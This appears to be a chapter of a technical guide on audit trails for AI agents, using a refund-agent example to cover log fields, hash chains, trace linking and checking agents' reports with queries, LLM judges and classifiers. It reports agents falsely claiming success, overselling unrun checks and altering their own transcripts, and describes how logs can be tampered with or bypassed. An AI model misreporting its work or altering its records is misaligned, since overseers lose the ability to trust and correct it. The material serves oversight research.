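The shop's payment system in the refund example keeps a ledger whether or not anyone plans an audit. Much of an agent's work leaves no such record unless somebody arranges one before the run. Arranging one means deciding what each entry in the audit trail will hold, recording it somewhere the agent doesn't control, connecting the entries of different agents, and protecting them all from later changes.

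### What one entry holds

An entry should let a stranger work out which agent did what, on whose behalf, with what permission and with what result. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) requires each audit event to identify at least the agent, the user or system it acts for, and the tool or resource it used. The event must also record the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, the time, and a number that links the event to related ones. Any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any later withdrawal of permission must be included too.

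Zhao and colleagues point out that this minimum omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. For a refund, those details are the request and the amount. Without them, the log could show 400 refund calls but not who was supposed to get the money. Zhao and colleagues also want the record to identify the versions of the model, the tools and the approval rules, so an auditor can tell whether the agent that ran is the one the company documented.

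An entry for one refund might look like this:

| Field | Sample value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 218 | Makes a missing entry visible |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 21:14:07 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Agent and version | refund-4, version 2.3, with the model's version | Identifies what was running |
| Acting for | Support manager, account M-12 | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| Task | RUN-1103-4 | Groups one subagent's work |
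| Parent task | RUN-1103 | Connects the subagent to the whole run |
| Tool | Refund tool, version 7 | Identifies the action |
| Inputs | Request 317, $42.00 | Determines the effect |
| Permission decision | Allowed under refund policy 3.2 | Shows which rule applied |
| Result | Accepted, payment reference P-90417 | Leads to the matching ledger entry |

A refund can go through even if the reply never arrives. The harness should therefore record a timed-out call as "no reply after 30 seconds", not "failed", so that a later agent doesn't assume it has to pay again. It is safer to write one entry when the call goes out and another when the reply comes back, because the first entry still shows the attempt if the harness crashes in between.

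Some decisions also depend on what the agent read. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece recommends recording where important inputs came from, when the agent retrieved them and whether they influenced a decision. The refund agent works from a fixed policy, so recording the policy's version number may be enough. If an agent bases its decisions on customers' emails, the record needs to include a reference to each email.

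### Where to record it

The log entries have to come from software that the agent doesn't control, because a log the agent writes is just a longer version of its own report. That software is usually the harness, a gateway that the agent's requests must pass through, or the system that carries out the action.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The messages and tool calls it handles | What a program does once the agent has started it, and anything the harness itself discards |
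| Gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it | Actions that take another route |
| System acted on | Effects inside that system | Requests that never arrived, and often which agent sent a request |

The harness is the easiest place to start recording, since it already runs the tool calls. But its record is usually the only one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including finished harnesses and toolkits for building them. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. A model from another company also found none, though it gave one framework partial credit.

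A harness's record can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per message. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the message and saved neither the message nor the rejection. For this reason or one other, messages were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had kept their own log.

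That outside log had two parts. A gateway between the harness and the model recorded every request and reply, and a monitor recorded every program started and every file changed. In a harder case, the researchers rigged a harness to turn failing test results into passes before they reached either the model or the saved record. The gateway also logged the false results, because the harness had sent them to the model. But the monitor had logged each test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. These codes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter.

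A gateway's record is complete only if all of the agent's connections go through it. Dai and colleagues confined 84 of their runs to a network whose only exit was the gateway, and no outside connection bypassed it. The shop could get a similar guarantee by giving the payment credential to the gateway instead of the agent, so that an agent that bypassed the gateway could not issue a refund.

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that each tool or service an agent calls record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. They acknowledge that this won't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the systems collude. For the refund run, a gateway in front of the payment system would record the agent's attempts, and the payment ledger would record their effects.

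### Linking subagents to the parent task

The four subagents in the refund run produce four sets of entries, and a reader needs to see that they belong to one job. Software engineers already have a way to do this. A span is the record of one operation, with a start, an end, its own number and the number of the operation that started it. A trace is the set of spans that share a trace number, and it forms a tree:

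```
refund run (trace RUN-1103)
├─ invoke_agent refund-1      requests 1–100
├─ invoke_agent refund-2      requests 101–200
├─ invoke_agent refund-3      requests 201–300
└─ invoke_agent refund-4      requests 301–400
   ├─ execute_tool refund     request 317: accepted
   └─ execute_tool refund     request 318: no reply
```

The parent agent left the timeouts out of its report, but anyone who opened this trace would find them under the fourth subagent.

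The names in the tree come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. It also defines fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation. For systems with several agents, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, adds that each subagent needs its own name, and that the calling agent should emit the span for the call so that the handoff appears in the trace.

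These conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they are marked as in development, and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. One change renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search under the old name would miss newer entries. It helps to store the conventions' version with the entries.

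A system can also follow OpenTelemetry's conventions without recording enough for an audit. The conventions make the text of messages optional. Monitoring software often saves only a sample of traces, and the conventions list fields that can help it select which ones to keep. A sample is fine for measuring speed, but an auditor couldn't tell a refund that never happened from one whose trace the software discarded.

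A trace also doesn't show what each agent had permission to do. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that existing ways of passing trace numbers between systems need additional fields for identity, delegation and permission. They propose a separate record for each delegation, listing the agent that delegates, the agent that receives the authority, what the receiving agent may do and when its authority expires. If the parent's delegation allowed the fourth subagent to refund only requests 301 to 400, an auditor could see that a refund it made for request 250 was outside its authority. Another type of record would show each change in permission, including approvals and withdrawals, so an auditor could determine what an agent was allowed to do at any given time.

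### What agent products export by default

An export sends entries to a separate system as the agent works. Without one, the audit trail may be only the transcript on the machine where the agent runs. In Claude Code, the customer has to turn exporting on, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists prompt text and tool inputs as disabled by default. Counts, individual events and traces are separate exports, each with its own switch.

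Traces in Claude Code are in beta and off by default. Turning them on doesn't add the text of prompts, tool inputs or tool results, each of which has a separate setting. Even with all of these settings on, Claude Code exports no output for some tools, according to Anthropic's documentation. For the others, it exports output only if the call succeeds. If a refund call raised an error, the trace would mark the failure but would not contain the tool's output. By default, Claude Code also cuts each piece of content at 60 KB.

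Administrators can fix the address that receives the exports so that developers can't redirect them. To stop a developer or a project's settings file from switching an export off, the administrator also has to lock the choice of exporter.

According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), OpenAI's Codex command-line agent exports similar events, including each tool result and each decision to approve, deny or abort a tool call. By default, the event for a user's prompt records its length but hides its text. By contrast, Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that exports from Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, include full detail and that administrators configure them centrally.

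With the usual defaults, then, the shop could learn that an agent had called a refund tool and when, but not which request it had paid or how much. The easiest way for the shop to find out what its setup records is to run one refund that succeeds and one that times out, then try to fill in every field of the sample entry using only the exported data. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a similar exercise with a consequential action that an agent took the previous week.

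### Protecting the entries

Smyth and colleagues, discussing another organisation's findings, note that agents under test have altered their own transcripts. People with administrator rights can also alter records, and a migration or a full disk can destroy them by accident.

The basic protection is to give the agent no credential for the log, and to let the software that writes entries add them but not change or delete them. In Dai and colleagues' test, the two parts of the outside log used separate database accounts, so neither could write entries under the other's account. Storage services can also enforce append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones for a set period.

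Those measures try to prevent changes. A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and the chain calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, h_i is its hash, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀.

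In a toy version, each entry is a refund amount in dollars and h₀ is 1. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the refund amount and dividing by 997. The first refund is $42, so the first hash is 1 × 31 + 42 = 73. The table shows three refunds and what happens if someone later changes the second from $15 to $95.

| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recalculated hash |
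|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42 | 73 | $42 | 73 |
| 2 | $15 | 284 | $95 | 364 |
| 3 | $60 | 888 | $60 | 377 |

If the forger changes only the amount, a checker will calculate 364 for the second entry, find 284 in the log and know that something is wrong. The third hash changes too, even though the third refund is the same. A forger could easily get around the toy function, because $1,012 in the second entry would give the same hash as $15. A real log uses a function such as SHA-256, which is designed to make such a match infeasible to find.

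*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides what agents may do and records each decision on a separate machine, uses a chain of this kind in which each hash also covers a sequence number. When the checking software finds a break, it reports whether a number is missing, an entry doesn't match its own hash, or an entry doesn't match the one before it.

A forger who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the hashes. The altered chain of 73, 364 and 377 is consistent, so checking the log alone won't reveal the change. But if an outside party holds a copy of the last original hash, 888, it won't match the forger's 377. Whoever runs the log must have no control over that copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log within the same organisation may provide evidence of tampering but still requires trust in the operator. An auditor could hold the copy, for example,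 or a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time it received it.

An outside copy protects only the entries made before it. If the shop sends out a hash every hour, someone who takes over the log can still rewrite up to an hour of entries. For the refund run, the shop should send the hash no later than the end of the run, before the second agent starts closing tickets.

The model provider may already hold a useful outside copy of the agent's model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored versions of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and each matched their own log exactly. They checked only one provider, and such copies cover what passed between the harness and the model, not what happened in the payment system.

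Checking a single entry in a chain is inconvenient, because linking an early entry to the latest hash means recalculating everything in between. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries, someone who has the third and a trusted copy of the root needs only the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two. They can then recalculate the root and compare it with the trusted copy.

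The number of hashes in this inclusion proof grows very slowly, by one each time the log doubles in size. For a million entries it is

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9

so 20 hashes are enough. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes 640 bytes. For the shop's 400 refunds, nine hashes would do. The shop could therefore prove to a bank that one customer's refund entry was in the log without showing it any other customer's. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* gives Certificate Transparency as an example of such a log. It is a public, append-only record of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves.

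Several groups are working on standards for logs of this kind. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using SCITT for agents' audit records. SCITT is an IETF design in which a separate service registers a signed statement in an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt is evidence that the record existed in that form when the service registered it. Their proposal, last updated in September 2026, is an individual draft with no formal standing. The IETF's document list *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* includes a draft from May on signed records of the authorisation behind an agent's actions.

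The draft with the minimum fields is further along, since an IETF working group has adopted it. It began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but an IETF draft creates no legal duty. According to Zhao and colleagues, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. An organization that builds its audit trail now will probably have to rename some fields later.

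### False and missing entries

People sometimes call all these measures sealing a log. A seal can show that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then made the harness write false records as it ran. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

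A seal also can't reveal an action that was never logged. In another part of Zhao and colleagues' invented email case, the agent's March log is signed and its chain is intact. The log holds three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Without the gateway's record, nobody would have known about the fourth email.

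Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's own log can't establish that it is complete. Their proof compares two agents. One sends two approved emails, and the other also sends an unapproved one but leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so no test that uses only the log can tell the agents apart. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of hashes don't help, because they protect only submitted entries.

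Sequence numbers can reveal some missing entries. If the gateway numbers each call before passing it on, deleting an entry leaves a gap, such as 217 followed by 219. Niemi reports that events exported from Claude Code and Cowork carry a sequence number. But a call that bypasses the gateway never gets a number, so the sequence looks complete. Deleting the last few entries leaves no gap either, so the outside party should hold the latest number as well as the latest hash.

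The other remedy is to compare the log with another system's records and look for entries missing from either one. A refund in the payment ledger with no matching entry in the gateway log suggests that an action went unlogged. If the gateway log records a refund that the ledger lacks, the call may have had no effect, or the entry may describe something that never happened.

Dai and colleagues measured how well this works by comparing harnesses' records with their outside log. In 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and wrongly flagged none of the unaltered records as containing invented material. Reaching this accuracy can take some adjustment. In an earlier set of runs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules planned beforehand also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of those false alarms occurred because the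 last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the gateway had no copy to compare.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for protecting it from change. When the researchers gave individual records to Claude Sonnet 5, it recognised 49% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three, recognised 37%. The researchers had made the alterations hard to spot, so clumsier ones might be caught more often, but finding nothing suspicious in a log is still weak evidence that it is intact.

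### Storage, personal data and secrets

Storage costs depend mostly on how much text each entry holds. If an entry like the sample takes about 1 KB and each refund produces two, 400 refunds a night come to less than 300 MB a year. Recording everything that passes between the harness and the model can take far more, because the harness sends the whole conversation again with each call. In a single session of 400 steps that each add 1 KB, the requests add up to

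1 + 2 + … + 400 = 80,200 KB

or about 80 MB, compared with 400 KB for the new text alone. It is therefore much cheaper to store each piece of text once and refer to it afterwards. Dai and colleagues calculate that their outside log needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The version they stored was 2.78 times the size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each rewrite.

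Some agents need less logging than this. Infosecurity Magazine suggests stricter logging for agents that can move money, change records or send messages outside the company than for those that summarise public documents.

Full text also includes personal data, such as customers' names, addresses and complaints. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend keeping such content in a separate store and registering only its hash. A hash doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. Anyone with the hash of a phone number can hash every possible phone number until one matches. Adding a long, secret random value before hashing prevents this. Even then, the registration reveals when something happened, and a trace number shared between companies could let them connect one customer's activities.

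Logs can also collect the passwords and access tokens that agents' tools use to prove they have permission. The IETF draft recommends recording a token's identifier or hash and never the whole token. If the refund log held a working payment credential, anyone who could read the log might be able to issue refunds. Agent products therefore have a good reason to hide tool inputs by default, but doing so also hides the amounts that an auditor needs. The shop can avoid this conflict by having the gateway record a few chosen fields, such as the request number and the amount, and leaving full-text logging off.

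Privacy rules may require the shop to delete personal data after a time, while other laws and policies set minimum periods for keeping records. Deleting an entry would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from a hash of each entry's content and storing the encrypted content separately. When the retention period ends, the software erases the content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry to record the erasure. The chain can still pass its check, and the decision and its outcome remain. If the refund log worked this way and kept request numbers outside the erased content, the shop could still find a customer's refund years later, after erasing her name and messages.

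## Checking a report against the audit trail

An audit trail is useful only if somebody compares the report with it. The checker first lists the report's claims, finds the audit trail entries relevant to each one, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The checker then searches the audit trail for actions that the report leaves out.

Auditors call the first direction vouching and the second tracing. In a financial audit, vouching means taking an entry in the accounts and looking for the document that supports it, which exposes invented entries. Tracing means taking a document, such as a delivery note, and looking for it in the accounts, which exposes omissions. For an agent's work, the report corresponds to the accounts and the audit trail to the documents.

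### The refund run in both directions

Suppose the refund agent had written a longer report with four claims. Vouching might give these results:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All 400 requests refunded" | The payment ledger has no entry for 28 of them | Contradicted |
| "No refund was over $200" | The largest entry in the ledger is $180 | Supported |
| "I checked each amount against the order" | The transcript is complete and contains no order lookups | Contradicted |
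| "All customers notified by email" | The mail system's log for that night is missing | Unsupported |

The last two rows both involve missing evidence, but only one contradicts the report. A missing entry counts against a claim only if the record would have included it had the claim been true. A complete transcript would show the order lookups, so their absence contradicts the agent's claim that it made them, even if every amount is right. Without the mail log, a reviewer can't tell whether the emails went out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, similarly distinguishes evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that fails to support it.

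An error in the log doesn't necessarily contradict a report of success. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in agents' work on websites and desktop programs, and the agents later recovered from 725 of them without help. The checker therefore has to read the later entries too. In the refund run, a call that timed out may be followed a few lines later by a successful retry. If the first call also went through, the agent refunded the customer twice.

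To vouch for "all 400 requests refunded", the checker looks up each request number in the ledger. This finds the 28 unpaid requests but can easily miss duplicate refunds, because the checker has no reason to keep looking after finding one refund for a request. Tracing starts from the ledger entries and checks them against the report. It finds the three duplicate refunds, because they don't match a report of one refund per request, but it misses the 28 unpaid requests, because they have no ledger entries.

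Comparing totals doesn't reliably reveal either fault, because the gap of 25 between 400 and 375 matches neither the number of unpaid requests nor the number of duplicates. If the agent had made 28 duplicate payments instead of three, the ledger would hold 400 entries and the totals would match, even though 28 customers would still be waiting for payment.

A single query can cover both directions by counting the ledger entries for each request on the ticket system's list. It should also list any entry that matches no request, in case the agent refunded someone who had not asked.

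Tracing is harder when the log covers more than payments, because a short report rightly leaves out most of what an agent did. The checker can usually skip lookups and focus on actions that changed something, spent money, sent a message outside the company, widened a permission or switched off a check. An omission matters if knowing about it would have changed what the reader did.

### Queries and fixed rules

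Checks that ordinary software can make should come first, because they need little enough computing to run on every report and give the same result each time. The ledger count is one. Another is a rule that flags any report of passing tests when the transcript contains no test command or the last test command failed. Such rules work only for claims that somebody anticipated, in wording that the software can recognise.

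A query can also be wrong, because it relies on somebody's idea of the right answer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined logs from the airline tasks of tau-Bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test that Advani used. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had LLM judges assess whether the agents deserved to fail, and checked the tasks by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of these, the stored answer conflicted with the policy that the agents had to follow. When the faulty tasks were excluded, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If the newer test has kept any of these errors, some of the reports that Advani counted as false were true.

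Kirgis and colleagues conclude that nobody can safely interpret agents' test results without reading the logs. They answer three objections, all of which also apply to a working refund system.

An end state that looks right can hide a bad action, so it isn't enough to check that the refunds are in the ledger. In the airline logs, simulated customers talked some agents into credits, refunds or upgrades that the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores. A query that checks only whether each request has a refund would count a forbidden refund as a success. Some claims, such as "I read every file", have no end state to query. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that a test should predict how an agent will behave later, and a lucky shortcut may not work next time. This matters less to a manager who only wants to know what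 happened last night.

Another objection is that better tests would make log reading unnecessary. Kirgis and colleagues answer that agents find shortcuts that no test designer foresaw, as they do with any fixed set of rules.

The third objection is that reading logs at scale requires LLM judges, which are expensive and need checking themselves. Kirgis and colleagues think a model that is an unreliable agent can still read logs competently, because looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also expect reading to cost less than running more tests. The evidence on LLM judges supports their view only when the question is narrow.

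### What LLM judges get wrong

Advani asked the five judges a broad question, whether the agent had completed its customer-service task. Each judge also gave a confidence between 0 and 1, which Advani converted into a suspicion score. Advani summarised the scores as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

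The best AUROC, 0.64 (the 64% mentioned earlier), came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. With the message included, the same model scored 0.58. The comparison used only about 200 runs, so the difference could be due to chance, but another result also suggests that closing messages misled the judges. Advani had them rate honest failures as well as false successes. Neither kind of run completed its task, so a good judge would have been equally suspicious of both. But in 70% to 82% of pairs, the judges were more suspicious of the honest failure, such as an agent admitting it could not issue a refund, than of the false success, such as an agent confidently announcing a refund it had not issued.

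On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the judges' best score was only 0.54. They saw a bare list of the agent's calls, with no confident prose to mislead them, and Advani concludes that they took long sequences of calls as a sign of success. All 200 of these runs had failed. Half were false successes, which the agent had reported as completed, and half were honest failures. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5, so the 0.54 is fairly weak evidence against the judges. The scores well below 0.5 are more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 when it had the task and a reminder that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change. It was still more inclined to think the task had been completed in the false successes than in the honest failures.

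These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models do much better on narrower questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether a long piece of agents' work met a single criterion, such as whether the agent had kept its hidden instructions out of its messages. They compared the answers with labels that people had agreed on, using balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria the work did not meet. On transcripts of coding agents, GPT-5.4 did best with 89.4%, close to the human annotators' average of 90.5%. On research reports, which were much shorter, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7%.

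Several of their findings affect how to set up a judge:

- Ask one question at a time. When a single request contained four or five criteria about a coding transcript, every model they tested did worse, often by more than ten percentage points.
- Repeat the question. Taking a majority vote over three to five answers from the same model helped, but further votes added little, because they can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.
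- Use a different model for a second opinion. On coding transcripts, the errors of three leading models overlapped by only about 21%. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps.

Criteria about tool use were among the hardest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 72% on them. This is another reason to search for tool calls with software and to use a judge for questions that require understanding language, such as whether a reader told that "a few calls timed out" would realize that customers were unpaid.

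Even a good judge needs the whole record. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, showed seven models the same runs in full and then with parts hidden. When they replaced a subagent's work with only the result it returned, the models lost 30.9% of the verdicts they had got right on the full runs. When they cut out the early history, as a harness may do in a long session, the models lost 20.3%. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of all the lost verdicts. A judge of the refund run therefore needs the four subagents' transcripts as well as what the parent agent saw.

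When judges could not see enough, those told simply to give a verdict tended to give wrong ones, while those told to cite evidence first more often gave none. Sheshanarayana and Goli counted both outcomes as losses, so requiring evidence could make a judge look worse. On one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 17.8% of its correct verdicts on delegated work when it judged directly and 30.6% when it had to cite evidence. A workflow should let the judge answer "can't tell", which is much safer than a wrong "yes" for someone deciding whether to close 400 tickets.

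### A rubric and a sceptic

The rubric published with a search of 8,600 coding transcripts for overselling is a written procedure for reaching a verdict, and it follows the same steps as vouching. The judge collects every statement the agent made about the state of the work, including checklists and notes attached to code changes, but leaves out plans, questions and honest caveats. The judge then checks each claim against the transcript. A claim counts as overselling if the evidence contradicts it or if it reports a check that the agent never made.

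The rubric then has three checks to prevent unfair verdicts. An accurate statement must have been easy for the agent to make. Any caveat must name the particular gap, so "let me know if you hit issues" does not excuse an unrun test. And a reasonable user must be likely to base their next step on the false belief. In one session that passed, the agent reported that 256 tests had passed and that it had skipped eight, as the test output showed. It also guessed, without evidence, why somebody had made an earlier change to the code, but the guess did not count because nobody would act on it.

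The rubric took several rounds to write. Claude Fable wrote the first version from a description and sample transcripts. The researchers ran it on 100 random sessions, read the cases it marked as severe, compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand, and rewrote it where it went wrong. Their second model, the sceptic, had to write the strongest argument that the agent had done nothing wrong before deciding whether to overturn a severe verdict.

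The sceptic reviewed only severe verdicts, so it could remove false alarms but could not find cases that the first judge had missed. This suited researchers who wanted to avoid overstating how often agents misbehave. For a shop, missed cases are the greater risk, so it would do better to have its second model argue against the "no problem" verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues likewise argue that a search for rare, serious actions, such as deleting a database, should miss as little as possible, because a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. They recommend deciding which kind of error matters more before writing the rubric, then testing the finished rubric against human labels on transcripts that nobody used to write it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose of the analysis.

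### Attaching evidence to each claim

A verdict is more useful if the reader can see the evidence for it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents software that runs beside a coding agent and turns its session into a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. A link labelled "supports" connects evidence to a claim, and one labelled "checked_by" connects a change to the test that examined it. A reviewer can start from the final claim and follow the links back to the original log entries.

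In one of the two examples, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, and finished by reporting a passing test run. The graph showed that the agent had worked in two stages. It first wrote the function and tested its main behaviour. It then looked at how the library handles missing points in a network, added a safeguard and tested that separately. The links in the graph show which behaviour the tests covered, which a reader could not learn from "tests pass" alone.

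A language model groups and links the log entries, and Kim and colleagues warn that the groups and links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They treat the graph as an aid to finding evidence and keep the original entries visible beside it. Their examples show how a reviewer could use the graph, but they did not measure whether it helps reviewers find more faults. *Soei* (2026), a similar system for teams of coding agents, stores a confidence level and the supporting log entry numbers with every inferred link, so a reader can check a doubtful link against those entries.

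Another approach is to ignore the agent's report and build a new one from the log. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) first have a model break the user's request into separate requirements. At each step of the log, the model proposes which requirements the agent treated as met and which ones the evidence supports. Each proposal must cite a log entry, and ordinary software discards any proposal whose citation doesn't lead to a suitable one. If the agent acted as though a requirement was met but the log contains no evidence for it, the software labels the requirement "ungrounded". In the refund run, each of the 28 unpaid requests would get this label if the agent had moved on without a successful reply.

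The researchers compared these structured reports with versions that people had written by hand from the same logs. On average, the reports got 81.6% of the requirements right, compared with 6.1% when the model filled in the whole form in one attempt. The scoring was strict, because any error about a requirement at a given step made that item wrong. Both methods used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the gap came from dividing up the work and checking the pointers. All the logs came from question-answering tasks, and the comparison covered only 32 of them.

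The structured reports also made judging easier. The researchers had a model write a plain-language account of each run in three different ways, and people judged 16 of the 86 accounts unfaithful to the log. An LLM judge that compared the accounts with the structured reports identified 14 of those 16, but it also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted. A refund team could compare the agent's own report with a structured one in the same way. But Vineis and colleagues note that the method can't explain anything the harness failed to record in the log.

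### Simple text classifiers

Advani found that a much simpler text classifier could outperform the LLM judges at picking out suspicious reports. The classifier learns from past runs which words and two-word phrases are more common in false successes than in real ones, and adds up their weights to score a new run. On customer-service tasks it had not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. A fine-tuned language model with 184 million parameters did no better.

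| Share of runs flagged | False successes caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, but comparing this result with the classifier's is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the classifier sorted and about 45% of those the judge sorted. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could therefore have caught only about 22% of the false successes.

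Much of the classifier's 0.83 may also come from differences between the domains. Telecom runs supplied 44% of the real successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a classifier that could only recognise telecom conversations would score about 0.71. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83, but a more complex one got worse.

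On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of calls scored 0.95 at separating agents that wrote "success" from those that wrote "fail". This score is of little use to a manager, who can already read what the agent wrote and needs to know whether a report of success is true. Every run in the test had failed, so the score doesn't measure how well the classifier can tell true reports of success from false ones.

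A team that wants its own classifier must first check its past reports against a second record to find out which were false. If that check is as quick as a ledger query, the team may as well run it on every report instead of using a classifier. A classifier is more useful where each check takes a person an hour, but it still needs new examples when the agent's model changes. One trained on conversations from 2024 models scored 0.73 on those from newer models.

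### What a flag is worth

A detector's flags can be mostly wrong even when the detector is fairly accurate, because most reports are true. Suppose 1,000 reports claim success and 70 of them are false, about the rate in Advani's data. If we assume a detector catches 60% of the false reports and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, it will flag 42 false reports and 93 true ones.

| | False reports | True reports | Total |
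|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 93 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 837 | 865 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The detector raises 135 flags, and 42 of them (31%) are right. In general, if a share *p* of reports is false, and the detector catches a share *c* of the false ones and wrongly flags a share *w* of the true ones, the share of flags that are right is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

The detector also leaves 28 false reports unflagged. The check lowers the share of false reports from 7% overall to 3.2% among those without a flag, which is still too high to rely on an unflagged report for an important claim.

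A more accurate detector would still raise many false alarms. If a judge classified 89.4% of both true and false reports correctly, matching GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy on coding transcripts, it would catch about 63 of the 70 false reports. It would also wrongly flag about 99 true reports, so fewer than four in ten of its flags would be correct.

The first detector gives very different results where false reports are common. In the long file reviews, about 63% of the reports that mentioned no gap came from incomplete reviews. If 630 of 1,000 reports were false, the detector would flag 415, 91% of them correctly. But 43% of the unflagged reports would be false, so the absence of a flag would be weak evidence that a report was true.

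A flag is therefore a reason to check the second record, but it doesn't show that the report is wrong. Anyone who corrected customers' accounts based on the 135 flags alone would introduce 93 new errors.

### When the record contradicts the report

When a check finds a contradiction, the first step is to stop the handoff. In the refund run, the harness should hold back the report before the second agent closes any tickets. If the agent has already closed them, somebody should reopen the 28 tickets.

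The checker should then make sure that the record itself is right. A payment system may post late refunds the next morning, or the query may have used the wrong date. The checker should run the query again just before anyone pays the 28 customers, because paying someone whose refund has since appeared would create another duplicate. The checker can also ask the agent what went wrong. The agent may name a cause, such as a lost connection, but its answer is a new claim that also needs evidence.

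The correction should be a new entry that refers to the original report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original report | RUN-1103: "all 400 refunded" |
| Finding | Contradicted: 28 requests have no refund and 3 have two |
| Evidence | Ticket system's request list, compared with the payment ledger at 8:10 a.m. on 4 November |
| Instruction | Keep the 28 tickets open; do not issue further refunds for the 3 duplicates |
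| Not checked | Whether the money has reached customers' banks |

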